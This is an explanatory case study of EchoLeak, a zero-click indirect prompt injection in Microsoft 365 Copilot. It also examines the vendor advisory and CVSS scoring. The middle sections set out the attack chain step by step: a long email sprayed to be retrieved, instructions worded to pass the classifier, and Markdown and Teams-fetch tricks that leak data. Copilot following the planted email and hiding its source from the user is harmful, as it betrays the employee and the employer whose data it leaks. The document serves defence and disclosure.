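# The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, written as a security advisory and as a safety investigation report

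## What was EchoLeak, and what are the two ways of reporting it?

EchoLeak is a chain of security flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software for businesses. Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found it in January 2025. They showed that an outsider could make Copilot send an employer's confidential data to a server outside the company by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers in May and published a short notice on 11 June 2025, under the number CVE-2025-32711. There are no known victims.

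That notice is a security advisory, a vendor's short, standardized statement of what a flaw affects, how severe it is, what to do and who found it. Aviation and some other industries also produce safety investigation reports, which are longer. They explain how an event became possible and recommend changes, without assigning blame or liability. EchoLeak has an advisory but no publicly known investigation report.

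### How Copilot answers a question

Employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams to draft emails, summarize documents and search company records. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of the flaw (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. By July 2026 Copilot had 30 million paid seats, roughly seven percent of Microsoft's commercial Microsoft 365 customers, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company.

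Copilot uses a large language model to write its answers. The model has learned from a large amount of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its training doesn't cover one company's contracts or last week's meetings, so Copilot finds emails, files and chats related to a question and adds them to the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and combining it with a language model is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

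Microsoft's documentation for administrators describes how Copilot answers an employee's question. Copilot first looks for related material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to an organization's Microsoft 365 data. It then adds what it finds to the question, sends both to the model, and returns the model's answer to the employee. Someone who asks when the Lisbon project starts might get an answer drawn from a planning document and a colleague's email, even though they mentioned neither.

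Copilot draws on a wide range of material. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' write-up, lists the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history. Microsoft's current user guide, *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, adds meetings, the web and anything the user attaches.

A model's context is all the information it is given to write an answer. Ravia explains that Copilot's context consisted of the conversation so far, any data it had retrieved, and some details loaded beforehand, such as the names of the user and the organization. An EchoLeak email could extract any of it.

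Copilot retrieves only what the employee asking the question already has permission to see. This stops one employee from using Copilot to read another's private files, but it does little about a stranger's email, because employees are allowed to read their own inboxes. Copilot could therefore place an outsider's message in the same context as internal documents.

### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to act on. The model receives its whole context as text, and Reddy and Gujral point out that it may treat any part of that text as an instruction, whoever wrote it. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, rather than prompting the model directly.

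In a harmless example, an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarize several caterers' offers for a staff lunch. One caterer has added a line at the bottom of its email asking that any summary of the message end with a recipe for lemon cake. The assistant returns a summary of the menus and prices, followed by the recipe. The caterer has no access to the assistant, but the model follows the sentence in the email as though the manager had written it.

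In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, compared a system like Copilot to "a person that does everything he reads." The comparison exaggerates a little, because Microsoft ran an injection classifier, a filter meant to catch prompt injections before they reach the model, and Aim's researchers had to word their email to get past it. The email asked Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address, which the victim's browser would then request automatically.

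Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to click, download or approve anything. The victim still had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an email that mentions employee onboarding or leaves of absence and takes effect when the recipient asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Goldman instead describes Copilot scanning incoming mail in the background and acting on what it reads. The finders' write-up supports SecurityWeek's version. Ravia spends a good part of it on ways to make Copilot retrieve the email in response to as many different questions as possible, which would have been pointless if Copilot had acted on every message that arrived.

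Aim presented EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, a system that acts with some independence toward a goal. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral consider the earlier attacks largely theoretical because none had led to a confirmed breach, but EchoLeak did not lead to one either, so this does little to set it apart. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend: earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very limited data, and EchoLeak had neither restriction.

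### From discovery to publication

Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, or working out from the outside how it functions. Once the researchers had a working attack, they took it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. The dates that follow come partly from press coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and partly from the CVE record, the flaw's public, numbered entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces that record in full.

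| Date (2025) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, finds EchoLeak and reports it to Microsoft | Goldman; Infosecurity Magazine |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-32711 | GCVE |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix | Goldman |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw | Goldman |
| May | Microsoft completes a fix on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install | Reddy and Gujral; Infosecurity Magazine |
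| 11 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim publishes its write-up | GCVE; SecurityWeek |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. The CVE record gives the exact times when the number was reserved and published. The report of a failed first fix comes from Gruss's account to a journalist, and nobody has said publicly what that fix changed or what Microsoft discovered in May. The reservation on 9 April shows only that Microsoft had set a number aside, so linking it to the first fix, which came the same month, is an inference.

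Gruss also said that Microsoft took five months to deal with the flaw, which he called "on the (very) high side" for such a problem. That period runs from the report in January to publication in June. If Microsoft finished the fix in May, the repair took about four months, though the exact days in January and May are not public. Gruss said the process took so long because the flaw was new, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete.

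The write-up is now dated 31 May 2025, which does not match this sequence. Goldman reported on 11 June that Aim had revealed the flaw that day, and Willison linked to the write-up the same day. So the public learned of EchoLeak on 11 June, and the reason for the earlier date is unknown.

The discrepancy may be related to a change of ownership, although nothing confirms this. On 3 September 2025 Cato Networks (2025), a network security company, announced that it had bought Aim Security, and Cato now hosts the write-up on its site. The announcement cited EchoLeak as an achievement of Aim's research team, and the write-up recommends Aim's protective software. Both companies therefore had a commercial interest in making the flaw sound important, which is a reason for caution about their larger claims, such as that EchoLeak was the first practical attack of its kind. This interest matters less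 for the technical steps, because the write-up gives enough detail for other specialists to examine them.

### A near miss

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia wrote that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. The copy of Microsoft's advisory in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the third-party vulnerability database exploitDog, has "No" in the field for exploitation. On 14 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment to the CVE record, entering "none" under exploitation.

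These four statements agree, but they do not come from four separate investigations. Aim could observe little beyond its own tests. Presumably only Microsoft, if anyone, could have searched for other attacks across all of Copilot's customers, and its press statement did not explain how it had checked. Neither Microsoft nor Aim reports any victim, but it is unknown how thoroughly anyone looked.

In safety work, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but is not known to have done so. The term fits EchoLeak loosely. When two aircraft pass too close, both have people on board, whereas the only known attackers in EchoLeak were researchers who meant to report what they found. Still, the flaws were in a product that companies used every day, and Ravia believed that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so companies that used Copilot before the fix were very likely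 at risk. The period of risk ran at least from January to May 2025. Its beginning is unknown because Microsoft has not published the date on which the flaws entered the product.

### The advisory and the investigation

Microsoft, the vendor, wrote the advisory on EchoLeak. Its readers defend companies' computer systems and need to know whether they use the product, how bad the flaw is, and what they must do today. Usually they must install an update, but for EchoLeak there was nothing to install. According to the copy in exploitDog, customers don't need to take any action, and Microsoft issued the notice for transparency.

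A safety investigation aims instead to keep the same kind of event from happening again. Its author ideally has access to the internal evidence and no stake in the outcome. Administrators may read the report, but it is mainly for people who design, buy or regulate similar systems, including those at companies not involved in the original event. These readers need to know which decisions and conditions made the event possible, because they may be about to repeat them.

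Microsoft's incomplete first fix, in April, shows how much the purposes of the two reports differ. Knowing about it was of no practical use to an administrator reading the advisory in June, because the service was already safe from this attack. An investigator would consider it one of the more valuable facts in the story, and would ask why the fix was incomplete and whether Microsoft's own testing or something else revealed the remaining problems in May. Another company trying to repair a similar assistant could learn a good deal from the answers.

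Aim's write-up, which fits neither form, explains step by step how to carry out the attack. It is the best public evidence of what went wrong technically. But Aim's researchers studied Copilot from outside, so they could show that a safeguard failed but couldn't see why Microsoft had built it that way or what its engineers knew at the time. Reddy and Gujral rely heavily on the write-up for their account of the attack, so their agreement with it adds little independent confirmation.

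The advisory examined below is a real document, but the investigation report is a draft written here from public evidence, without interviews with Microsoft's staff or access to its records. Each finding in the draft is therefore marked as established (directly supported by public evidence), inferred (a reasoned conclusion from that evidence), or unknown.

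## How did one email get company data out of Copilot?

Microsoft had placed several safeguards between an outsider's email and a company's data, and Aim's researchers found a way past each. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain. They appear to be the prompt injection, a gap in the filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, and a way around the allowlist of web domains from which the Copilot page may load images. The rest of the attack relied on features that worked as Microsoft intended.

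Nearly all the public evidence for these steps comes from Ravia's write-up. Reddy and Gujral analyzed that account without reproducing the attack or running experiments, so their paper can help explain the steps but not confirm them. Microsoft acknowledged and fixed the flaw, which supports Ravia's account overall, though not every detail.

In this invented example, Dana works for a furniture maker. In the morning she asks Copilot to summarize a confidential memo about her company's plan to buy a competitor, Norwood, for €40 million. Later, in the same conversation, she asks how to apply for a leave of absence. An unopened email from an outsider has been in her inbox since the day before.

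### Getting Copilot to retrieve the email

The email has no effect until retrieval adds it to Copilot's context. According to Microsoft's documentation on semantic indexing, Copilot searches content, including the user's mailbox, by meaning as well as by keyword. It represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor can therefore find one that contains "excited" or "amazed" but not "praise." Aim's researchers had to guess at the method, and Ravia assumed that Copilot compared vectors but noted that it might not.

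An outsider doesn't know what Dana will ask. An email about one subject has one position among all these vectors, and only questions close to that position will retrieve it. Ravia describes two ways to make retrieval more likely, under the name "RAG spraying." The attacker can send many emails on different subjects or, as Aim did, send one very long email that the retrieval system will cut into pieces, each with its own position.

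The researchers first considered a more technical way to spread the pieces out. They suspected that swapping or adding a few characters would leave a text understandable to a language model but change its vector considerably. They tested this on an OpenAI program that produces such vectors. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science, scored higher. But the researchers didn't know which program Copilot used, and they needed to know that to place the altered copies well.

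The researchers settled for a simpler email, written as a set of guides to common personnel matters with the same hidden instructions under each one. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics but gives no success rate, so the chance that any one question would set off the attack is unknown.

One of the guides in Dana's inbox supposedly covers leaves of absence, so Copilot retrieves that piece of the email when she asks her question. The permission check allows this because the email is in her mailbox.

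### Passing the injection classifier

The injection classifier should have kept the email away from the model. Microsoft (2025) describes a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updates. In its security documentation for Copilot, Microsoft mentions injection classifiers "at multiple layers" but doesn't name a product, so it is only an inference that Copilot used Prompt Shields. It is also unknown whether the classifier examined emails when they arrived or when Copilot retrieved them.

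Aim's researchers got past the classifier by wording their email's instructions as a request to Dana, with no mention of an AI or an assistant. Office workers get requests by email all day, and a useful classifier has to let those through. The wording gives it little basis for identifying an attack, because the same sentence can be an ordinary request when Dana reads it and an attack when Copilot does.

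Ravia thinks such emails are hard but not impossible to detect, partly because there are few good examples of real attacks to train classifiers on. Microsoft has tried to supply more. It ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to defeat defenses against prompt injection, and it released over 370,000 of their prompts. These prompts may still differ a good deal from an email written to fool one particular product.

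More examples would not entirely solve the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on filters for known bad wording, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier is more flexible than a list of forbidden phrases, but Microsoft calls its classifier a probabilistic defense, meaning it makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. The company says it expects some injections to get through and designs its systems so that these will do no harm. By that standard, the classifier's failure was tolerable, and the later safeguards should have protected Dana's data.

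### Using an outsider's text to select insiders' data

The model's context now contains Dana's question, the morning's conversation about Norwood and the outsider's email. The model follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that context, and selects the planned purchase. Ravia notes that Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose skill at following complicated instructions made it useful to an attacker as well as at work.

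Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation," meaning that an attacker's instructions in untrusted material make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The outsider has no right to read the Norwood memo, but Copilot can read it on Dana's behalf, and the outsider uses the email to exploit that access.

Copilot used only data that Dana was allowed to read, although the term can suggest that it broke into files it had no permission to open. Goldman, for instance, describes a hacker tricking a model into handling data beyond what it is "authorized or intended" to handle. In EchoLeak, the access was authorized, but the use was not intended. Copilot's restriction to the user's own permissions worked, and it would have protected payroll files that Dana could not open, but it did not protect the memo, which Dana could open.

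A second limit was that the instructions in Ravia's write-up draw on what is already in the context, whereas Goldman's account has Copilot "digging into internal files" on the attacker's orders. If Dana had asked about her leave in a new conversation, the attacker would probably have obtained only what Copilot retrieved for that question, along with details such as her name and her employer's. The attacker could reach Norwood because she had earlier asked for a summary in the same conversation.

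The model followed the email because it does not process instructions and data separately. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." In security, a program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks certain privileges gets it to use its own on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that with language models they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

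One way to reduce it is to label outside text more clearly. Microsoft's article describes a technique called Spotlighting, which might, for example, insert a special character between all the words of an outside document and tell the model to ignore any instructions in text marked that way. This defense is also probabilistic. It is unknown whether Copilot treated incoming emails this way in January 2025, and Ravia does not list the technique among the safeguards that Aim bypassed. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a policy that administrators can now use to keep outsiders' messages away from Copilot altogether.

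Willison doubts that "LLM scope violation" deserves its own name, because prompt injection has always exploited models' inability to consider where text came from. Ravia defends the term by comparing it to "stack overflow", which names one kind of buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into memory than there is room for. Ravia argues that having the narrower name was important for developing a specific protection against stack overflows. Willison seems right that the mechanism is not new, and Ravia also classifies EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection. The new term may still be useful to engineers, because it suggests they could check whether text from outside the company is steering the use of data from inside it, which doesn't depend on suspicious wording.

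### The first version: a link to click

At this point the model had selected the secret, but nothing had left the company. Copilot could not email it to the attacker on its own. According to Microsoft's documentation, a person must initiate or approve any action that could send content out, such as sending a message.

The researchers used a web address instead. An address can carry extra information after the name of the site, and the site's server can record all of it. The email's instructions make the model write an address on the attacker's server that ends with the secret, in a form like "Norwood-40-million." When someone opens that address, their browser sends the secret to the attacker.

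Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which the Copilot page turns into headings, links and pictures. In a Markdown link, the address usually comes directly after the words the reader will click, but it can also go elsewhere in the text, connected to those words by a label. Copilot's filter recognized the first form but missed the second. Willison writes that Microsoft had "forgotten" the second form, but the reason for the gap is unknown.

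Unlike the classifier, the link filter seems to have been what Microsoft calls a deterministic defense, one that can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers such defenses where possible. But the guarantee applies only to the cases the designers covered, and an attacker who finds a case they left out can use it every time.

This gave Aim its first complete attack chain. Dana would see a link in Copilot's answer about her leave, and if she clicked it, the attacker's server would receive the Norwood plan. She might not click, though she would have some reason to trust a link from her employer's own assistant.

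### Replacing the click with an image

When a browser displays a page that contains an image, it automatically requests the image from the image's address. If the model includes an image in its answer and puts the secret in the image's address, Dana's browser will try to send the secret without any action from her.

Copilot's filter also removed outside images, but it missed those written in Markdown's alternative form, just as it did with links. The EchoLeak attack used such an image. Microsoft already knew that attackers could use images to get data out. Its article says that the company blocked the technique after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported an earlier case, and that it looks for variants of every flaw that outsiders report.

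The image version still failed at first because of the allowlist. A web page can give the browser a content security policy, a set of rules about what the page may load and from where. The Copilot page's policy allowed images only from listed domains, and the attacker's domain was not listed. Dana's browser would have refused to request the picture, so the secret would not have reached the attacker.

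### Through SharePoint and then through Teams

The allowlist that Ravia reproduces has nearly thirty entries, many of them for Microsoft's own services. Several entries cover every address under a domain. The researchers looked for an allowed service that would pass a request on to a server of their choice.

According to Ravia, a browser that expects an image will not run any code it receives or follow a redirect, which is an instruction to go to another address. The allowed service therefore had to contact the attacker's server itself, through a server-side fetch, which is a request that a company's own server makes to an outside address on someone else's behalf.

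Aim looked first at SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites and shared files. Any customer, including an attacker, can set up a SharePoint site, and the allowlist covered all such sites. Microsoft no longer lets customers run their own code on SharePoint's servers, which ruled out the simplest approach. The researchers instead found a SharePoint function that fetches material from outside addresses for display on a site. They could put the address of the attacker's server, with the secret attached, inside the function's own address. The browser would allow the request because it went to SharePoint, and SharePoint would then contact the attacker's server.

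The SharePoint version worked from beginning to end without Dana clicking a link in Copilot's answer. However, she would have to be signed in to SharePoint and accept an invitation to the attacker's site, which she had never heard of.

The researchers removed that requirement with Microsoft Teams. One of the Teams services on the allowlist, which Reddy and Gujral describe as a service for producing previews, fetched content from outside addresses without needing an invitation. In the final version, Dana's browser asks Teams for an image as soon as Copilot's answer appears. Teams requests the address it has received, and the attacker's server records "Norwood-40-million." The allowlist worked as written throughout, but it controlled only the browser's requests, and the request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's servers.

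Willison calls the Teams service an open redirect, which would mean it redirected Dana's browser to the attacker's server. Ravia, who had first-hand knowledge of the attack, says Microsoft's server made the request and a redirect would not have worked. Reddy and Gujral write that the attacker would see a request from either Microsoft or the victim's own internet address. Ravia's account is the best evidence available. If it is correct, a company watching its own network would have seen only a connection to Teams, and most offices that use Microsoft's software connect to Teams constantly.

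Closing these particular exits did not end the problem: Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reports three more zero-click chains in Copilot.

### Hiding the source

Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which would have given Dana a chance to notice that a stranger's email was involved. Ravia counts these references among the safeguards that Aim bypassed. In the email, the attacker told the supposed recipient never to mention it, using compliance as a pretext, and Copilot left the email out of its answer. The safeguard depended on the same model that was already following the attacker's instructions.

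This step made the theft harder to notice but wasn't necessary for it, since the browser would have requested the image even if Copilot had named the email. Reddy and Gujral expect that a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Dana would have her answer about leave, and the email that caused the leak would still be unopened in her inbox.

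## What does Microsoft's advisory say, field by field?

Microsoft published its advisory on EchoLeak in the Security Update Guide, its public catalog of product flaws. It also wrote the CVE record, because the CVE program lets Microsoft number and describe flaws in its own products. The official description and first severity score therefore both came from the company responsible for the flaw. Vulnerability databases, national cybersecurity agencies and security companies then copied Microsoft's entries.

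The table combines the CVE record, as GCVE reproduces it, with exploitDog's copy of the advisory. The evidence for the last row is weaker and is discussed below.

| Field | Entry for EchoLeak | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Title | M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability | Administrators, to see the product and the kind of harm |
| Description | One sentence on "Ai command injection" | Anyone who wants the flaw in brief |
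| Affected version | "-" | Scanning software, to compare with what a company runs |
| Tag | "exclusively-hosted-service" | Administrators, to filter out flaws they cannot fix |
| Customer action | None | Administrators, to plan their work |
| Weakness class | CWE-77, then CWE-74 from February 2026 | Developers and researchers, to count and compare kinds of mistakes |
| CVSS base score | 9.3 out of 10 | Security teams, to decide what to deal with first |
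| Publicly disclosed, exploited | No, no | Security teams, to judge whether to look for a break-in |
| Exploitation forecast | "Exploitation Less Likely" | Security teams, to judge how soon attacks might come |
| Acknowledgments | Aim Labs and, it seems, a Microsoft researcher | Finders, for recognition |

### The description and the affected version

Microsoft attributes EchoLeak to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot", which lets "an unauthorized attacker" disclose information over a network. "Unauthorized" means that the attacker needed no account, and "over a network" means that they could be anywhere on the internet. The sentence seems to follow a template that lists a type of mistake, a product, an attacker, a kind of harm and the attacker's position. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62453* (2025) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, with the same parts in the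 same order, but there the attacker is "authorized" and works "locally." An administrator with dozens of new flaws to sort can compare such sentences quickly.

The affected version field contains a dash. For software that companies install themselves, this field usually gives a range of version numbers, and a scanning program can check whether a computer's version falls within it. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers have no version number to check. The dash also doesn't distinguish Copilot before the fix from Copilot after it. In November 2026, about eighteen months after the fix, the CVE record still listed the product as "affected." Microsoft's machine-readable advisory for a similar flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, lists the product under "fixed", which is more useful to a program that reads only the data.

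Some databases handled the missing version badly. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an entry in a Russian security company's database, tells readers to make sure they have the Copilot version from May 2025 or later, which they have no way to do. OpenCVE, a service that tracks changes to CVE records, wrongly states that the vendor has provided no fix or workaround. Both entries seem to treat Copilot like installed software, although it is a service that only Microsoft can repair.

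The "exclusively-hosted-service" tag is meant to prevent this confusion. Microsoft adds it when customers don't need to take any action, and its Security Update Guide has a matching column that administrators can use to filter out such flaws.

Security analysts also treated the advisory differently from an ordinary patch. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, and the EchoLeak advisory came out a day later. *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*, a monthly review by the security company Sophos, described EchoLeak in a short paragraph but left it out of the month's statistics. It did the same with a flaw in Power Automate, another Microsoft product, that Microsoft had fixed earlier in June. These two flaws had the highest CVSS scores in the review, 9.3 and 9.8, and without them Sophos's count of flaws scoring 9 or more was zero. That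 makes sense for readers who want to know what to install, but anyone using the count to judge how serious Microsoft's flaws were that month would miss the two with the highest scores.

### The weakness class

Of all the advisory's fields, the CWE field comes closest to explaining why the flaw existed. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a public list of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. A CWE number groups a flaw, which has its own CVE number, with similar flaws elsewhere, so developers can see which mistakes recur. Microsoft has said it uses CWE numbers to document root causes.

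Microsoft first classified the flaw as CWE-77, command injection. In a typical case, a program builds a command from text a user has typed, and the user includes a character that ends the intended command and starts another. The definition refers to such characters as "special elements", which the program should have neutralized, or made harmless. On 20 February 2026 Microsoft replaced CWE-77 with CWE-74, the broader class of injection flaws, without a public explanation.

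The broader class fits better. Its definition, reproduced in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), also describes the flaw as a failure to check the software's assumptions about what counts as data and what counts as control. EchoLeak turned an email, which should have been data, into control. But both definitions describe a failure to neutralize special elements, and the instructions in Aim's email were ordinary sentences. An engineer who took the class literally would look for dangerous characters to remove, which could have helped with the Markdown that got past Copilot's link filter but not with the instructions themselves.

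The list also has classes for AI, such as CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, which Microsoft used for the GitHub Copilot flaw of November 2025. That class would describe part of EchoLeak, since Microsoft 365 Copilot's filter failed to remove an outside image from the model's answer. A record can have more than one class, as the GitHub Copilot record does, but Microsoft gave EchoLeak only one at a time.

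Microsoft has not put all leaks from Copilot in the same class. It used CWE-77 again for a leak in August 2025, but used CWE-138, improper neutralization of special elements, for one in May 2026. It may have done so because of technical differences that it hasn't published. A researcher who searched for one of these numbers would find only some of the leaks, along with many flaws unrelated to language models. Old copies add to the confusion. For example, the entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, was last modified in August 2025 and lists CWE-77.

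### How Microsoft arrived at 9.3

A CVSS score turns a few fixed judgments about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. Microsoft used version 3.1, which calculates the base score from eight judgments. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* explains that the base score reflects features of a flaw that stay constant over time and assumes the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people use the product.

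The US National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, also scored EchoLeak. Its analysts added their judgments on 10 July 2025, a month after publication, according to the change history in the tracking site CVEFeed's entry, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025). They agreed with Microsoft on six of the eight judgments. The numbers in brackets are the weights that CVSS assigns to each judgment.

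| Judgment | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker strike? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| How complex is the attack? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Must a user do anything? | No (0.85) | No (0.85) |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's scope? | Yes, scope changed | No, scope unchanged |
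| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity (unauthorized changes) | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four judgments give a subscore for exploitability, or how easily someone could carry out the attack. The formula, from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, multiplies their weights by a constant:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9

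The last three judgments give a subscore for impact. CVSS first combines the losses so that each further loss adds somewhat less than it would alone. With Microsoft's values:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

The scope judgment determines what happens to that figure. When scope has changed, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.7

The second term is tiny here, about 0.004. CVSS then adds the two subscores, increases the sum by eight percent because scope has changed, and rounds up to one decimal place:

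1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

NIST counts no loss of integrity, so the combined loss is 0.56. It also treats the scope as unchanged, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.6, and the eight percent increase does not apply. The score is 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5.

Under the same formulas, NIST would have scored the flaw 8.6 if it had accepted only Microsoft's view of scope, and 8.2 if it had accepted only Microsoft's view of integrity. CVSS labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or higher "critical", so EchoLeak reaches "critical" only with both of Microsoft's judgments.

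Sources differ on the CVSS score. Positive Technologies, INCIBE and exploitDog give 9.3. The *Patch Tuesday Archive* (2025), in which the security research company STAR Labs lists Microsoft's monthly flaws, gives 7.5. It also labels the flaw "Critical", which can accompany a 7.5 because Microsoft assigns its own severity rating separately from CVSS.

In April 2026, NIST announced that, to avoid duplicated work, it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organization submitting a flaw had already scored it. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), users can still request a separate score by email. If Microsoft published the EchoLeak advisory today, its own score would probably be the only one in the record unless someone requested another.

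### What "scope changed" records

In CVSS 3.1, scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. The usual example is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and is supposed to be isolated from it. Scope changes if an attacker breaks out of the virtual machine and takes over the real one.

The scope value, "S:C" (changed), is the only place where Microsoft's advisory records that EchoLeak crossed a trust boundary, a line between parts of a system that should not trust each other equally. NIST's analysts entered "S:U" (unchanged). The description mentions an injection and a leak, but both can happen within a single component. The weakness class concerns the handling of input. "Unauthorized attacker" and the absence of required privileges describe the attacker's position before the attack, and the high loss of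 confidentiality describes the amount of harm. None of these fields shows that text from outside a company gained influence over data inside it.

Neither entry gives reasons, so these explanations are inferences. Microsoft may have reasoned that the flaw was in Copilot while the stolen data belonged to other services, such as Outlook and SharePoint, that have their own permissions. NIST's analysts may have reasoned that Copilot already had permission to read everything it leaked, so the harm stayed within what Copilot controlled. The finders' term "LLM scope violation" raises a similar question about where Copilot's scope ends. The two entries may disagree on integrity for a similar reason. The attacker altered Copilot's answer, which may be why Microsoft chose "low", but changed none of the company's stored files or emails.

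Microsoft's choice on scope seems better, because a reader would want to know that an outsider with no rights in the company could obtain documents that other services were supposed to protect. But scope in CVSS concerns boundaries between components, and the boundary that Ravia considers most important lay inside the model's context, between a stranger's email and an employee's files. CVSS 3.1 has no way to record that kind of crossing. "Scope changed" and "LLM scope violation" therefore refer to different things, and Microsoft may have chosen the first without having the second in mind.

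Microsoft's scores for other Copilot flaws don't settle what it meant. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-41486 · Microsoft · Copilot* (2025) covers a flaw from October 2025 that let an attacker manipulate Copilot's responses. That flaw has the same eight judgments as EchoLeak and the same score of 9.3. But the leak of May 2026, which Microsoft gave the same title as EchoLeak, has an unchanged scope and no loss of integrity, for a score of 7.5. That matches NIST's assessment of EchoLeak on every point. The advisories contain too little detail to tell whether the two leaks differed in ways that justify the different scores or Microsoft came to judge scope differently.

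FIRST has since dropped the scope judgment. In CVSS version 4.0, scorers rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. INCIBE's entry lists the version 4.0 score as "Pending analysis."

### Did the victim have to do anything?

Microsoft and NIST agreed that the attack needed no user interaction, but this is one of the more doubtful judgments in the record. CVSS 3.1 calls for "required" when a user must take some action before the attack can succeed. In the earlier example, the email had no effect until Dana asked Copilot about a leave of absence, and on a literal reading, asking a question is such an action.

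Still, there is a reasonable case for "none". This judgment mainly separates attacks that depend on someone's cooperation from those that do not. People can learn to refuse suspicious links or downloads, but nobody could train Dana to avoid asking her employer's assistant about leave. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attack did not rely on "specific user behavior", and the finders' long email covered many topics so that almost any question would work. CVSS also assumes a reasonable worst case, and an employee who uses Copilot all day will probably ask about one of those topics eventually.

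The choice had a large effect on the score. Choosing "required" would have lowered the weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability from 3.9 to 2.8, reducing Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5. Version 4.0 has a middle option, "passive", for attacks that need only limited, unwitting involvement from the user. That option describes Dana's part better than either one in version 3.1.

The low attack complexity rating also needs explanation, given that Aim's team spent about three months on its research. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that the attack required special wording and specially built links. But CVSS bases this rating on conditions the attacker can't control and ignores the effort of discovering the method. Once Aim had written a working email, someone else could have sent much the same text to other companies.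 The unknown success rate is a better reason to doubt the rating, because "low" implies that an attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly.

### "Unproven", although it worked

Microsoft added three judgments that can change over time. It entered "official fix" for the remedy, "confirmed" for confidence in the report, and "unproven" for the maturity of the exploit, meaning the method or code that an attacker would use. These reduce the base score of 9.3 to what CVSS calls a temporal score:

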